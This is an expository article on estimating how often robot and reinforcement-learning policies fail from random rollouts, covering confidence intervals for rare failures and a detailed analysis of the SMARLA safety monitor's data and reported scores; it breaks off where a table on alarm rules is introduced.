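# Estimating how often a policy fails from random rollouts, and learning to predict rare failures from the imbalanced data

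## Failure probability, labelled episodes and the basic statistics

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes, such as camera images or the angles of a robot's joints. The rule is usually a neural network, which engineers train by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or on human demonstrations. They usually can't prove that a trained policy is safe by analyzing its weights, so they run it many times, mostly in a simulator, and record what happens. Each run, from a starting condition to an end state, is called an episode or a rollout.

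We can estimate how often a policy fails from the share of episodes that failed. The same episodes can also train a failure predictor, a model that outputs the probability that an episode is or will become unsafe, so that an operator can be warned in time. Both estimation and prediction are hard when failures are rare, because even ten thousand episodes may contain only four failures.

### Random starts, the policy's own actions

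*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, represents a policy as a function from observations to actions and stores N evaluation episodes as N pairs, each containing an episode's conditions and its outcome. The datasets for rare failures have much the same form, with an outcome of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. An episode is unsafe if it breaks a stated safety requirement, and unsafe episodes are the positive class throughout.

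Random execution means running the trained policy from randomly drawn starting conditions. The policy chooses its actions just as it would in use, and any randomness in those choices is part of the policy. A starting condition covers whatever varies from one episode to the next, such as positions, speeds, lighting or friction. If the simulator also adds disturbances during the episode, the random numbers behind them count as part of the starting condition. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) formalize this in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center. They write X for the whole random trace of disturbances over a rollout of T steps, and f(X) for an indicator that equals 1 if the resulting trajectory enters a set of failure states and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then the expected value of f(X).

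A policy's failure probability is an expected value, so it is defined only relative to a stated distribution of starting conditions. An overview of black-box safety validation from Stanford AI Lab separates three goals. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure, which a search can do without knowing how likely the sequence is. Finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that some failure occurs both require a model of how probable the disturbances are. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define a policy's performance as its average over a specified distribution of objects, lighting, backgrounds and poses, with trials as independent draws from that distribution.

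A small experiment in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the distribution of conditions affects the failure rate. A pair of robot arms folded a T-shirt from five fixed initial arrangements, five times each. One policy succeeded in 18 of 25 runs, and all seven failures came from two of the five arrangements. Its observed failure rate was therefore 28% with all five weighted equally, 0% over the three easy arrangements and 70% over the two hard ones. Which figure is correct depends on the arrangements the robot will meet in use. After the lab was reorganised, the same policy failed all eight runs on four arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. The network was unchanged, so something in its surroundings had evidently changed.

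A test with a single fixed start is the extreme case. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, then replayed the clicks with a one-megabyte script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that resets each task to the same state, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the original model on 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, the appearance and the opening screen, the script's success rate was 6.9% and the model's was 45.7%.

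The estimate depends just as much on what counts as unsafe. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. When episodes are labelled automatically, the same ambiguity arises in choosing the threshold. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies without access to their internals, counts an episode as failed if the agent misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. It uses both conditions because an agent can avoid every safety violation by ending its episodes immediately. Checking only the goal would also miss failures, since one policy for a simulated car completed the task in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of them. The choice of budget also affects the estimate. For a different car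 policy under small adversarial disturbances, raising the budget from 25 to 100 lowered the average upper bound on the failure probability from 46% to 5%.

### The estimate and its error

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious estimator. Run n episodes, count the k unsafe ones, and take k/n as the estimate of p.

To find the standard error of the estimate k/n, let F be 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one. The mean of F is p. Since F² = F, the mean of F² is also p, so the variance of F is p − p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the count k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², so k/n has variance p(1 − p)/n and standard error √(p(1 − p)/n).

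For rare failures, the standard error should be judged relative to p. An error of 0.1 percentage points is negligible if p is 20%, but it is twice as large as p if p is 0.05%. Dividing the standard error by p gives a relative error of √((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and np is the expected number of failures, so the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of observed failures. Four failures give a relative error of about 50%, 25 give about 20%, and 100 give about 10%, whether they occur in two thousand episodes or two hundred million.

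Collecting a hundred failures takes about 100/p episodes, where p is the probability that an episode fails. That is 10,000 episodes if the policy fails once in a hundred runs, 100,000 if it fails once in a thousand, and a hundred million if it fails once in a million. For this reason, Lipkis and Agogino call direct Monte Carlo inefficient for rare failures. Importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of episodes needed by drawing failure-prone episodes more often and weighting each one to correct for the change.

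### When no failures turn up

With k = 0 the estimate is zero and the formula for its standard error gives zero too, which is plainly wrong. A useful statement is still possible. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Find the value of p at which this chance has sunk to 5%, and any larger value would have made the clean record less likely still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound:

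p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. This approximation is called the rule of three. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore support only the claim that p is below about 0.3%. A policy with a failure probability of 0.1% still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without failing, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 episodes without a failure.

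Physical experiments rarely come near such numbers. Badithela and colleagues report that a robot policy is usually evaluated on 20 to 40 trials. Zero failures in 20 trials bounds p at 14%, and zero in 40 bounds it at 7%. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 give any trial count. Among those that report a count for each task or condition, the most common was ten, and zero failures in ten trials bounds p at 26%.

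Simulation can give tighter bounds. GS and colleagues tested several policies, including a four-legged walker trained with a penalty on safety costs. It never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes, and they report an upper bound of 0.0004. This is higher than the 0.0003 given by the rule of three because they tested the policy under nine noise settings and wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds hold together. They split the 10% allowance for error equally among the nine bounds (a Bonferroni correction), so each gets about 1.1% and the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.5.

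They also calculate how many episodes it takes to certify, at 90% confidence, that p is at most 5%. With no failures, 45 episodes are enough. The requirement rises to 77 with one failure, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred, where the observed failure rate is 4.4%. Distinguishing a policy just under the limit from one just over it therefore takes many episodes.

GS and colleagues sensibly suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, but their thresholds hold for a number of episodes chosen in advance. Suppose p is exactly 5% and the tester passes the policy if none of the first 45 episodes fails, and otherwise continues to 77 and allows one failure. The policy passes at the first check 9.9% of the time and at the second another 4.6%, so one extra check brings the total risk of a wrong pass to 14.5% instead of the promised 10%. To address this, Abuelsamen proposes that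 anyone who stops early report a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that stays valid however often one checks.

### Intervals for small counts

An estimate from a handful of failures needs an interval around it. The quality of an interval is measured by its coverage, which is the fraction of intervals that would contain the true p if the whole experiment were repeated many times. A 95% interval should have about 95% coverage.

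The textbook formula, or Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with k/n used for the unknown p in the standard error. It works poorly when k is small. With no failures, its width is zero. With one failure in 1,000 episodes, it runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, though a probability can't be negative. It is also symmetric around the estimate, while the distribution of a small count is skewed. And because the standard error comes from the same data, a sample that happens to contain few failures gives an interval that is both too low and too narrow.

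The Wald interval's coverage does not improve steadily as n grows. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that for p = 0.5%, the true coverage of the 95% interval rises to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop comes from datasets with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all datasets of that size. The upper limit of their interval is 0.5006% at n = 591, just above the true value, and 0.4997% at n = 592, just below it. The 5% of datasets with no failures give intervals that miss the true value at both sizes.

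Textbooks try to avoid the problem with rules such as "use it only if np is at least 5". Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check such a condition, because p is unknown. They also show that even when the condition holds, the worst-case coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 87.5%, however large n becomes.

Two better intervals are in common use. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses the standard error that belongs to each candidate value of p instead of the one at the estimate. It contains every p that satisfies |k/n − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, with the two ends of the interval as its solutions:

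(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

At k = 0 the square root does not vanish, and the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.8/n.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does not use the normal approximation. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. Software computes both ends from quantiles of the Beta distribution. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the lower end as the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The bound for zero failures is the one-sided version of this interval, with the whole 5% on one side. Coverage is never below the nominal level for any n or p, which is why GS and colleagues chose this interval for certification, but the interval is usually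 somewhat wider than necessary.

If a policy fails in 5 of 1,000 episodes, its estimated failure probability is 0.5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is roughly 0.16% to 1.16%, the Wilson interval 0.21% to 1.17% and the Wald interval 0.06% to 0.94%. The first two are better, and they nearly agree on the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. The Wald interval puts that limit too low. Even the better intervals span a factor of five or more, so five failures show little more than that the policy fails more than once in a thousand runs and less than once in fifty.

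Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the very similar Jeffreys interval, for n up to 40, and find that the good alternatives differ little for larger n. They also note that Wilson's coverage drops sharply at some values of p very close to 0 and 1, and rare failures have p close to 0. When the expected number of failures is just under 0.18, coverage falls to about 84%, because a single failure then produces an interval that lies wholly above the true p. Such an interval errs towards caution because it overestimates the failure probability. A tester who wants guaranteed coverage can use Clopper-Pearson.

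When n is very small, coverage depends heavily on the choice of interval. D'Oro and colleagues simulated three runs per configuration, a typical budget for computer-use agents, with success rates modelled on their own benchmark, where most configurations either always or never succeeded. The 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95% of the time.

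### Independence

Every formula so far assumes that the episodes are independent draws from the stated distribution. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a newly drawn state before each episode and draw all noise again, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next. An experimenter can easily leave out part of this procedure without noticing.

The most obvious way to violate independence is to repeat random seeds. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic once the seed is fixed, running a seed again reproduces the same episode. In the example with 5 failures in 1,000 episodes, running every seed ten times would give 50 failures in 10,000. The Clopper-Pearson interval would shrink from 0.16%–1.16% to 0.37%–0.66%, even though the repeats add no information.

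Episodes that share a starting condition also provide less information than independent ones, depending on how correlated their outcomes are. If a tester runs m episodes from each start, and the outcomes of two episodes from the same start have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 starts, ten episodes each and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 episodes give as precise an estimate as about 180 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 100. The correlation in the T-shirt experiment was close to 1, since three of the five arrangements always led to success.

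D'Oro and colleagues measured how ignoring the grouping of runs affects confidence intervals. Their benchmark groups runs by configuration, configurations by task template, and templates by app. They built 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data with replacement many times and measuring the spread of the recomputed averages. Resampling only the individual runs gave intervals that contained the true average 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations too raised this to 56%, and adding the task templates raised it to 95%.

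So the sample size is the number of independent draws of whatever the claim generalises over. Abuelsamen argues that for claims about objects a robot has never handled, this is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. The same reasoning limits what 10,000 episodes can show in the experiments of GS and colleagues. They trained one policy per algorithm, from a single training seed, so their bounds apply only to those networks and could be quite wrong for a retrained copy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues do, however, recommend reusing starts when comparing two policies, so that neither gets easier shirts by chance.

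### Scoring a failure predictor

A failure predictor outputs a probability, and a threshold turns it into a decision to flag the episode as unsafe or let it pass. Each episode is either safe or unsafe and either flagged or passed, so it falls into one of four cells, which form the confusion matrix. The table shows these cells for two predictors on an invented test set of 1,000 episodes, 20 of them unsafe. One predictor is moderately good, and the other never flags anything.

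| Quantity | How to compute it | Moderate predictor | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | unsafe and flagged | 12 | 0 |
| False negatives (FN) | unsafe, not flagged | 8 | 20 |
| False positives (FP) | safe but flagged | 12 | 0 |
| True negatives (TN) | safe, not flagged | 968 | 980 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | undefined (0/0) |
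| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.2% | 0% |
| F1, unsafe class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall on unsafe and on safe episodes | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | plain average of the two classes' F1 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | average weighted by class size | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Both predictors have 98% accuracy, although one catches 12 of the 20 failures with 12 false alarms and the other catches none. Accuracy counts every correct decision equally, and 980 of the 1,000 decisions concern safe episodes, which any predictor can get right by never raising an alarm. Weighted F1 has the same defect, since such a predictor still scores 0.97.

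Precision and recall focus on the unsafe class. Precision is the fraction of flagged episodes that are unsafe, so it measures how far an operator can trust an alarm. Recall is the fraction of unsafe episodes that the predictor flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays near the lower one, so a predictor cannot get a good F1 just by flagging every episode to maximize recall. Balanced accuracy gives the silent predictor 0.50, the same as random guessing. However, it penalizes false alarms only lightly, and the moderate predictor scores 0.79 although half of its alarms are wrong.

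All of these figures except calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, are computed at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more episodes, so recall and the false-positive rate either rise or stay the same. Precision also depends on the failure share, the fraction of unsafe episodes in the dataset. It falls as that share falls, even if the predictor's recall and false-positive rate don't change. The failure share can differ from p because researchers often add failures to a dataset on purpose.

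Recall is a proportion estimated from the unsafe episodes, so the earlier intervals apply to it. With 12 of 20 unsafe episodes caught, the 95% Wilson interval is 39% to 78%. The false-positive rate is estimated from 980 safe episodes, and its interval is 0.7% to 2.1%. Another ten thousand safe episodes would narrow the false-positive interval but would not change the recall interval.

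## Building a labelled dataset by random execution: the SMARLA monitor

The most direct way to obtain unsafe episodes is to run the trained policy until it has failed often enough. *SMARLA* (Safety Monitoring Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents), by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), did this to train a runtime monitor, which predicts failures by updating the probability of a safety violation at every time step while the agent acts. The 2023 version covered two small control problems, Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, and a 2024 revision added a driving task.

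In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In Mountain-Car, the engine is too weak to climb the hill on the right, so the agent has to swing the car back and forth in the valley to build momentum. In Highway Driving, the agent steers a car on a three-lane road and observes other vehicles only within a certain range.

Each agent is a neural network that gives every available action a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it always acts the same way in the same state. Episodes differ only because of their starting conditions.

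### From an episode to a training example

Zolfagharian's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, describes the procedure in detail. The procedure draws an initial state, runs the trained agent until the episode ends, and labels the episode safe or unsafe. For each episode, it stores the label, the sequence of states and actions, and the Q-values of all actions in every state.

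A classifier can't learn much from these raw records because exact states hardly ever recur. The 2,200 Cart-Pole training episodes contain 424,962 states, or about 193 per episode, which is also the average episode length. Position, speed and angle are continuous, so a state in a new episode would almost never exactly match one from training.

SMARLA therefore sorts states into groups by their Q-values. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

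⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number and d is a bucket width chosen by the designer. For Cart-Pole, d is 0.11. Suppose the two actions have Q-values of 20.05 and 19.98 in one state, and 20.10 and 19.95 in another. Dividing by 0.11 and rounding up gives 183 and 182 both times, so the states share a group. A state with 20.15 for the first action would give 184 and fall into a different one. A larger d merges more states.

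One reason for using Q-values is that testers often have no access to an agent's weights or training data. The same monitor can also serve agents with very different inputs, since it doesn't use them. The drawback is that Q-values reflect only what the reward covers. In all three problems, a violation ends the episode early or brings a penalty, so danger should show up in the Q-values. But if a safety rule concerned something the reward ignores, a safe state and a dangerous one could have identical Q-values, and the monitor could not distinguish them.

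Next, SMARLA encodes each episode as a row of zeros and ones, with one position per state group. A 1 means the agent visited that group at least once during the episode. The row does not record the order of visits or how often the agent returned to a group. For the driving task, Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried a version that counts visits.

The last step is to train a random forest on these rows and their labels. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the episodes and limited to a random subset of the features at each split. The forest averages the trees' probabilities. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Monitoring of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a two-page summary of the project, that the random forest predicted more accurately than nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and single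 decision trees. They ruled out neural networks because they wanted a model light enough for a drone or a small robot.

During a run, the agent's row starts out nearly empty and gains ones as the agent reaches new groups. The forest is trained on rows from complete episodes, but here it has to predict at every step from the row so far. The complete row of an unsafe episode includes the groups visited just before the violation, which are the easiest to learn from and the least useful for an early warning.

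An agent in operation can also reach a group that never occurred in training. Zolfagharian considered stopping the agent when this happens, but chose to ignore the unknown group and continue with the known ones, because episodes contained only a few unknown groups. However, in experiments with STARLA, a testing method from the same thesis, new runs of a Cart-Pole agent added an average of 209 unseen groups to the roughly one thousand the model knew. Zolfagharian notes that a larger training set would give the model a wider range of groups to learn from.

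SMARLA also gives each predicted probability a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the spread of the trees' predictions divided by the square root of the number of trees. This interval measures how closely the trees agree. Adding trees narrows it even when no new failures have been added to the training data, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the forest learned from too few unsafe episodes.

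### What counts as unsafe

A Cart-Pole episode ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or the pole has stayed up for 200 steps. Only the first ending is labelled unsafe, because a cart that leaves the track could cause damage. An episode in which the pole falls is labelled safe, even though the policy failed at the task.

The published averages allow a rough guess at how much this choice matters. Unsafe test episodes lasted about 146 steps. If all the others had run the full 200, the overall average would have been about 194.7 steps, but it was 193.2. Dropped poles presumably account for the difference of 1.5 steps per episode. If poles fell about as early as carts left the track, dropped poles ended nearly 3% of episodes, and counting those episodes as unsafe would raise the failure share from about 10% to about 13%. If poles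 fell much later, more episodes must have ended this way.

The Mountain-Car label is more artificial. Zolfagharian and colleagues declared the left border dangerous and made reaching it end the episode with a reward of −200. Running out of time before reaching the goal does not count as unsafe, so every unsafe episode in this dataset exists because of a rule written for the experiment. The rule also changed the task itself, so relabelling stored episodes is not enough to add or remove it. The Cart-Pole rule is easier to revise, because the stored states show how each episode ended.

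In Highway Driving, an episode is unsafe if the car hits another vehicle within 30 steps. This limit affects the rate too, since a longer drive gives more opportunities to crash. If the risk per step stayed constant, doubling the limit would nearly double the share of unsafe episodes.

### The counts

The table gives the training and test data, with 95% Wilson intervals for the failure shares.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway Driving |
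|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe training episodes | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Failure share, training | 9.8% (8.6–11.1%) | 12.7% (11.4–14.1%) | 5.6% (4.9–6.3%) |
| Unsafe in 1,000 test episodes | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Failure share, test | 9.9% (8.2–11.9%) | 13.2% (11.2–15.4%) | 5.9% (4.6–7.5%) |
| States in the training data | 424,962 | 247,035 | 115,730 |
| State groups (features) | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
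| Groups per unsafe training episode | 7.7 | 47 | 0.6 |

For the test sets, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran each agent another 1,000 times. The training and test failure shares differ by less than half a standard error in all three problems, as we would expect if both sets came from the same distribution and nobody added extra failures to either. If so, each share is a Monte Carlo estimate of p for whatever distribution the initial states came from. The agreement doesn't show that the test episodes are new, because the shares would also agree if the test runs had reused random seeds from training.

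These agents fail often, which makes them convenient for studying failure prediction. They trained for only 70,000 to 90,000 steps with standard settings, and the driving policy crashes in one drive out of 18. Even so, two of the three problems have few unsafe episodes compared with the number of features. Mountain-Car has 47 state groups for every unsafe episode, and an average group contains only 19 of the 247,035 recorded states.

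With so many features, some will look like signs of danger by chance. Suppose 1,000 groups had nothing to do with safety and each occurred in two training episodes. Since 12.7% of the episodes are unsafe, about 1.6% of these groups, or 16, would occur only in unsafe episodes and look like perfect predictors of failure. A single decision tree could easily pick one of them. Averaging over many trees reduces the influence of any one such choice. Zolfagharian says that random forests were chosen in part because they can handle many features and resist overfitting.

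The ratio of features to failures is a poor guide to how hard the problem is, though. Mountain-Car had the best test scores despite having by far the worst ratio, and Highway Driving had the worst scores despite having the best ratio. A likely reason is that failures resemble one another more in Mountain-Car. Its state is just a position and a speed, and in the unsafe episode that Zolfagharian and colleagues examined closely, the car first gained momentum in the opposite direction from the car in safe episodes. If most failures begin this way, a few dozen examples may be enough. Driving failures probably vary more, because a state has 15 parameters and collisions depend on what other vehicles do.

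### Fixing the number of episodes or the number of failures

The round totals suggest that Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the number of episodes in advance and took whatever number of failures came up. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but not the number of failures. The design works well when p is 10%. If p were 0.1%, 2,200 episodes would yield 2.2 failures on average, with an 11% chance of none.

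The alternative is to keep running until m failures have occurred, which takes m/p episodes on average. At the Highway Driving rate, collecting 222 failures takes about 4,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 260.

The estimate of p needs a small correction under this design. The run always stops on a failure, so m/n, where n is the number of episodes it took, is too high on average. The error is largest for m = 1. If p is 0.1% and we stop at the first failure, 1/n averages about 0.7%, seven times the true value. The unbiased estimate, for m of at least 2, is

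(m − 1)/(n − 1)

It leaves out the final episode, whose outcome the stopping rule had already fixed. To see why it is unbiased, start with the probability that the m-th failure arrives at episode n. The last episode must be a failure, and the other m − 1 failures can fall anywhere among the first n − 1 episodes:

P(n) = C(n − 1, m − 1) p^m (1 − p)^(n − m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying C(n − 1, m − 1) by (m − 1)/(n − 1) turns it into C(n − 2, m − 2). Each term of the expected value is then p times the probability that failure number m − 1 occurs at episode n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the expected value of the estimate is p.

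The correction is negligible for large m. With 222 failures in 4,000 episodes, it changes the estimate from 5.55% to 5.53%, but with five failures in 1,000 episodes, it lowers the estimate from 0.5% to 0.4%. The lower end of the exact Clopper-Pearson interval stays the same. The upper end falls slightly, to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(m, n − m) instead of the Beta(m + 1, n − m) used for the fixed-size design.

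For training a failure predictor, I expect most teams would do better to fix the number of failures, m, because this guarantees the size of the unsafe class. But the run would never end if the policy never failed, so the plan also needs a maximum number of episodes. If the run reaches that maximum with fewer than m failures, the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate for a fixed number of episodes still holds.

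### Splitting by episode

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on a random 70% of their data and held back the other 30% to compare values of d. As d shrank and the number of groups grew, the forest's scores rose and levelled off. They eventually fell because the forest had too many features to learn from.

The SMARLA dataset had one row per episode, so splitting the rows kept each episode on one side. A designer building a monitor that predicts at every step could easily make the mistake of storing one row per time step and splitting the rows at random. The 2,200 Cart-Pole episodes would then become 424,962 rows. Consecutive rows of an episode are nearly identical, because each contains all groups visited so far, and they share the same label. With 70% of rows in training, 91% of test rows from the middle of an episode would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training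 set. The forest could score very well by matching test rows to episodes in the training set, so its score would reveal little about how well it predicts failures in new episodes.

The unit to split is whatever was drawn independently, so episodes that share a starting condition all belong on the same side.

A random split also leaves the number of unsafe test episodes to chance. For Cart-Pole, a 30% test set should contain 64 or 65 of the 215 unsafe episodes and will usually contain between 52 and 77, which is tolerable. If there were only ten unsafe episodes, the test set would have a 3% chance of containing none, and if there were two, a 49% chance. A stratified split avoids the problem by dividing safe and unsafe episodes separately, so that 30% of each go into the test set.

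Stratification can't make up for a shortage of unsafe episodes. With only three in the test set, recall can take only four values. Cross-validation makes better use of the unsafe episodes by using each one as a test case once. The designer divides the data into, say, five stratified parts and trains five forests, testing each on the part left out of its training.

The final test also needs episodes that weren't used to choose d, because the value that scores best on one set of episodes will tend to do worse on new ones. If the true recall is 90%, an estimate from 65 unsafe episodes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between values of d may be noise.

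### When failures are rarer

Random execution would take about 222,000 runs to collect the same 222 unsafe driving episodes from a better policy with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 110,000, the rate for a simulated humanoid agent studied by DeepMind, it would take about 24 million runs.

The amount of simulation is easier to judge in steps. The 4,000 driving episodes took 115,730 steps, more than the 70,000 used to train the agent. With episodes of the same length, 222,000 runs would take 6.4 million steps, about 90 times as many as the training, and 24 million runs would take about 700 million, or 10,000 times as many. That might be feasible in a toy simulator, but hardly in a detailed one and certainly not on a physical robot.

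Keeping the original budget of 4,000 episodes wouldn't work either. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs would produce about four failures, and one that fails once in 110,000 would have a 96% chance of producing none.

Zolfagharian and colleagues list the scarcity of unsafe episodes as a threat to accurate training, even though each of their datasets has more than 200 failures. They add that a monitor can't learn from what testing never turned up. Among 222 collisions, a type of crash that accounts for 1% of collisions would appear about twice on average, and would have an 11% chance of not appearing at all.

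It is still unclear how many failures a monitor like this needs. Zolfagharian and colleagues varied the bucket width, the alarm threshold and the rule for raising an alarm, but kept the number of unsafe training episodes fixed within each problem. It would be useful to retrain the forest on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 unsafe episodes and measure recall on the same test set each time. This would need no new simulation, since they released their data. I'd guess that recall levels off early for Mountain-Car and is still rising at 200 episodes for Highway Driving, but the published scores aren't enough to tell. To get more failures, they propose taking unsafe episodes from the later stages of the agent's training, when its policy is already close to the final one.

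## Precision, recall and F1 when 59 of 1,000 test episodes are unsafe

SMARLA's weakest results came from Highway Driving, where 59 of the 1,000 test episodes ended in a collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues scored the monitor at every time step. At step 10, they report a weighted precision of 96.3%, a weighted recall of 96.6%, a weighted F1 of 96.4% and a macro F1 of 82.1%. The monitor was missing 26 of the 59 collisions at that step, far more than a reader would expect from the weighted figures.

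Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car were easier than Highway Driving, where the monitor predicted 40 of 59 violations. In Cart-Pole, macro F1 reached 95% at step 59, and the monitor eventually predicted all 99 violations. In Mountain-Car, macro F1 reached 99.5% at step 50, and the monitor eventually predicted all 132.

### Recovering the counts from the averages

A weighted score is computed for each class and then averaged in proportion to class size. The recall of the safe class is the fraction of safe episodes that the monitor lets pass, so weighted recall is

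(59/1000)(TP/59) + (941/1000)(TN/941) = (TP + TN)/1000

Averaging the recall of each class, weighted by class size, gives the accuracy because the class sizes cancel. A monitor that never raises an alarm classifies all 941 safe episodes correctly and has an accuracy of 94.1%, so the published 96.6% is only 2.5 points better. Accuracy has long been the default measure. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which about 97% of published results were error rates, which are 100% minus accuracy.

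Zolfagharian and colleagues give no confusion matrix for step 10, but their scores are enough to reconstruct one. An accuracy of 96.6% means 966 correct decisions and 34 errors. F1 is then 2TP/(2TP + 34) for the unsafe class and 2TN/(2TN + 34) for the safe class, where TP is the number of unsafe episodes classified correctly and TN = 966 − TP is the number of safe ones. Only TP = 33 matches the published macro F1 of 82.1%, which is the plain average of the two class scores. It gives class scores of 0.660 and 0.982, whereas TP = 32 would give a macro F1 of 81.8% and TP = 34 would give 82.4%.

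The monitor therefore caught 33 collisions, missed 26, raised 8 false alarms and correctly passed 933 episodes. These counts reproduce the weighted precision of 96.3% but give a weighted F1 of 96.3% instead of the published 96.4%, which looks like a rounding mistake. If every published score could be off by one in its last digit, two similar confusion matrices would also fit, one with 32 collisions caught and 6 false alarms, the other with 34 caught and 10 false alarms. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates this kind of check by enumerating confusion matrices to see whether reported scores could have come from the same experiment.

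The same arithmetic works for the version of the monitor that counts how often the agent visited each state group. The table shows the reconstructed counts and the scores calculated from them.

| | Never flags | Visited or not, step 10 | Visit counts, step 10 | Visit counts, step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions caught | 0 | 33 | 39 | 50 |
| Collisions missed | 59 | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 | 17 | 9 |
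| Safe episodes passed | 941 | 933 | 924 | 932 |
| Accuracy (weighted recall) | 94.1% | 96.6% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| Macro F1 | 48.5% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| Recall, unsafe class | 0% | 56% | 66% | 85% |
| Precision, unsafe class | undefined | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| F1, unsafe class | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

At step 10, the monitor that counted visits caught six more collisions than the other and raised nine more false alarms. Accuracy fell slightly, macro F1 rose slightly and weighted F1 stayed the same. An operator couldn't tell from these averages that the two monitors behave quite differently. Counting visits is the better choice if a missed collision is worse than one and a half false alarms.

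Macro F1 is much more informative than weighted F1 here, but it still overstates how well a monitor detects collisions. Half of it comes from the safe class, whose F1 is close to 1 for almost any monitor, so an F1 of 0.66 on collisions gives a macro F1 of 0.82. Reporting the four confusion-matrix counts lets readers calculate the collision F1 directly.

The scores at step 10 also combine predictions made before a collision with predictions made at or after it. The 4,000 training drives contain 115,730 states. If every safe drive ran the full 30 steps, the unsafe drives lasted about 11 steps on average, so many of the test collisions had probably happened by step 10. The reconstructed counts still include all 59 unsafe episodes, so a drive that crashed at step 6 can count as detected at step 10 even if the predicted probability only reached 50% at impact.

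### From one time step to a whole episode

A monitor has to decide at every step whether to raise an alarm, and a single alarm makes the car brake or hand over control. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three rules for raising the alarm. One triggers when the predicted probability reaches 50%. The other two use the upper and lower ends of the 95% interval around that probability, which reflects how closely the trees agree. The table gives the average step at which each rule raised the alarm and the number of false alarms in 1,000 episodes.

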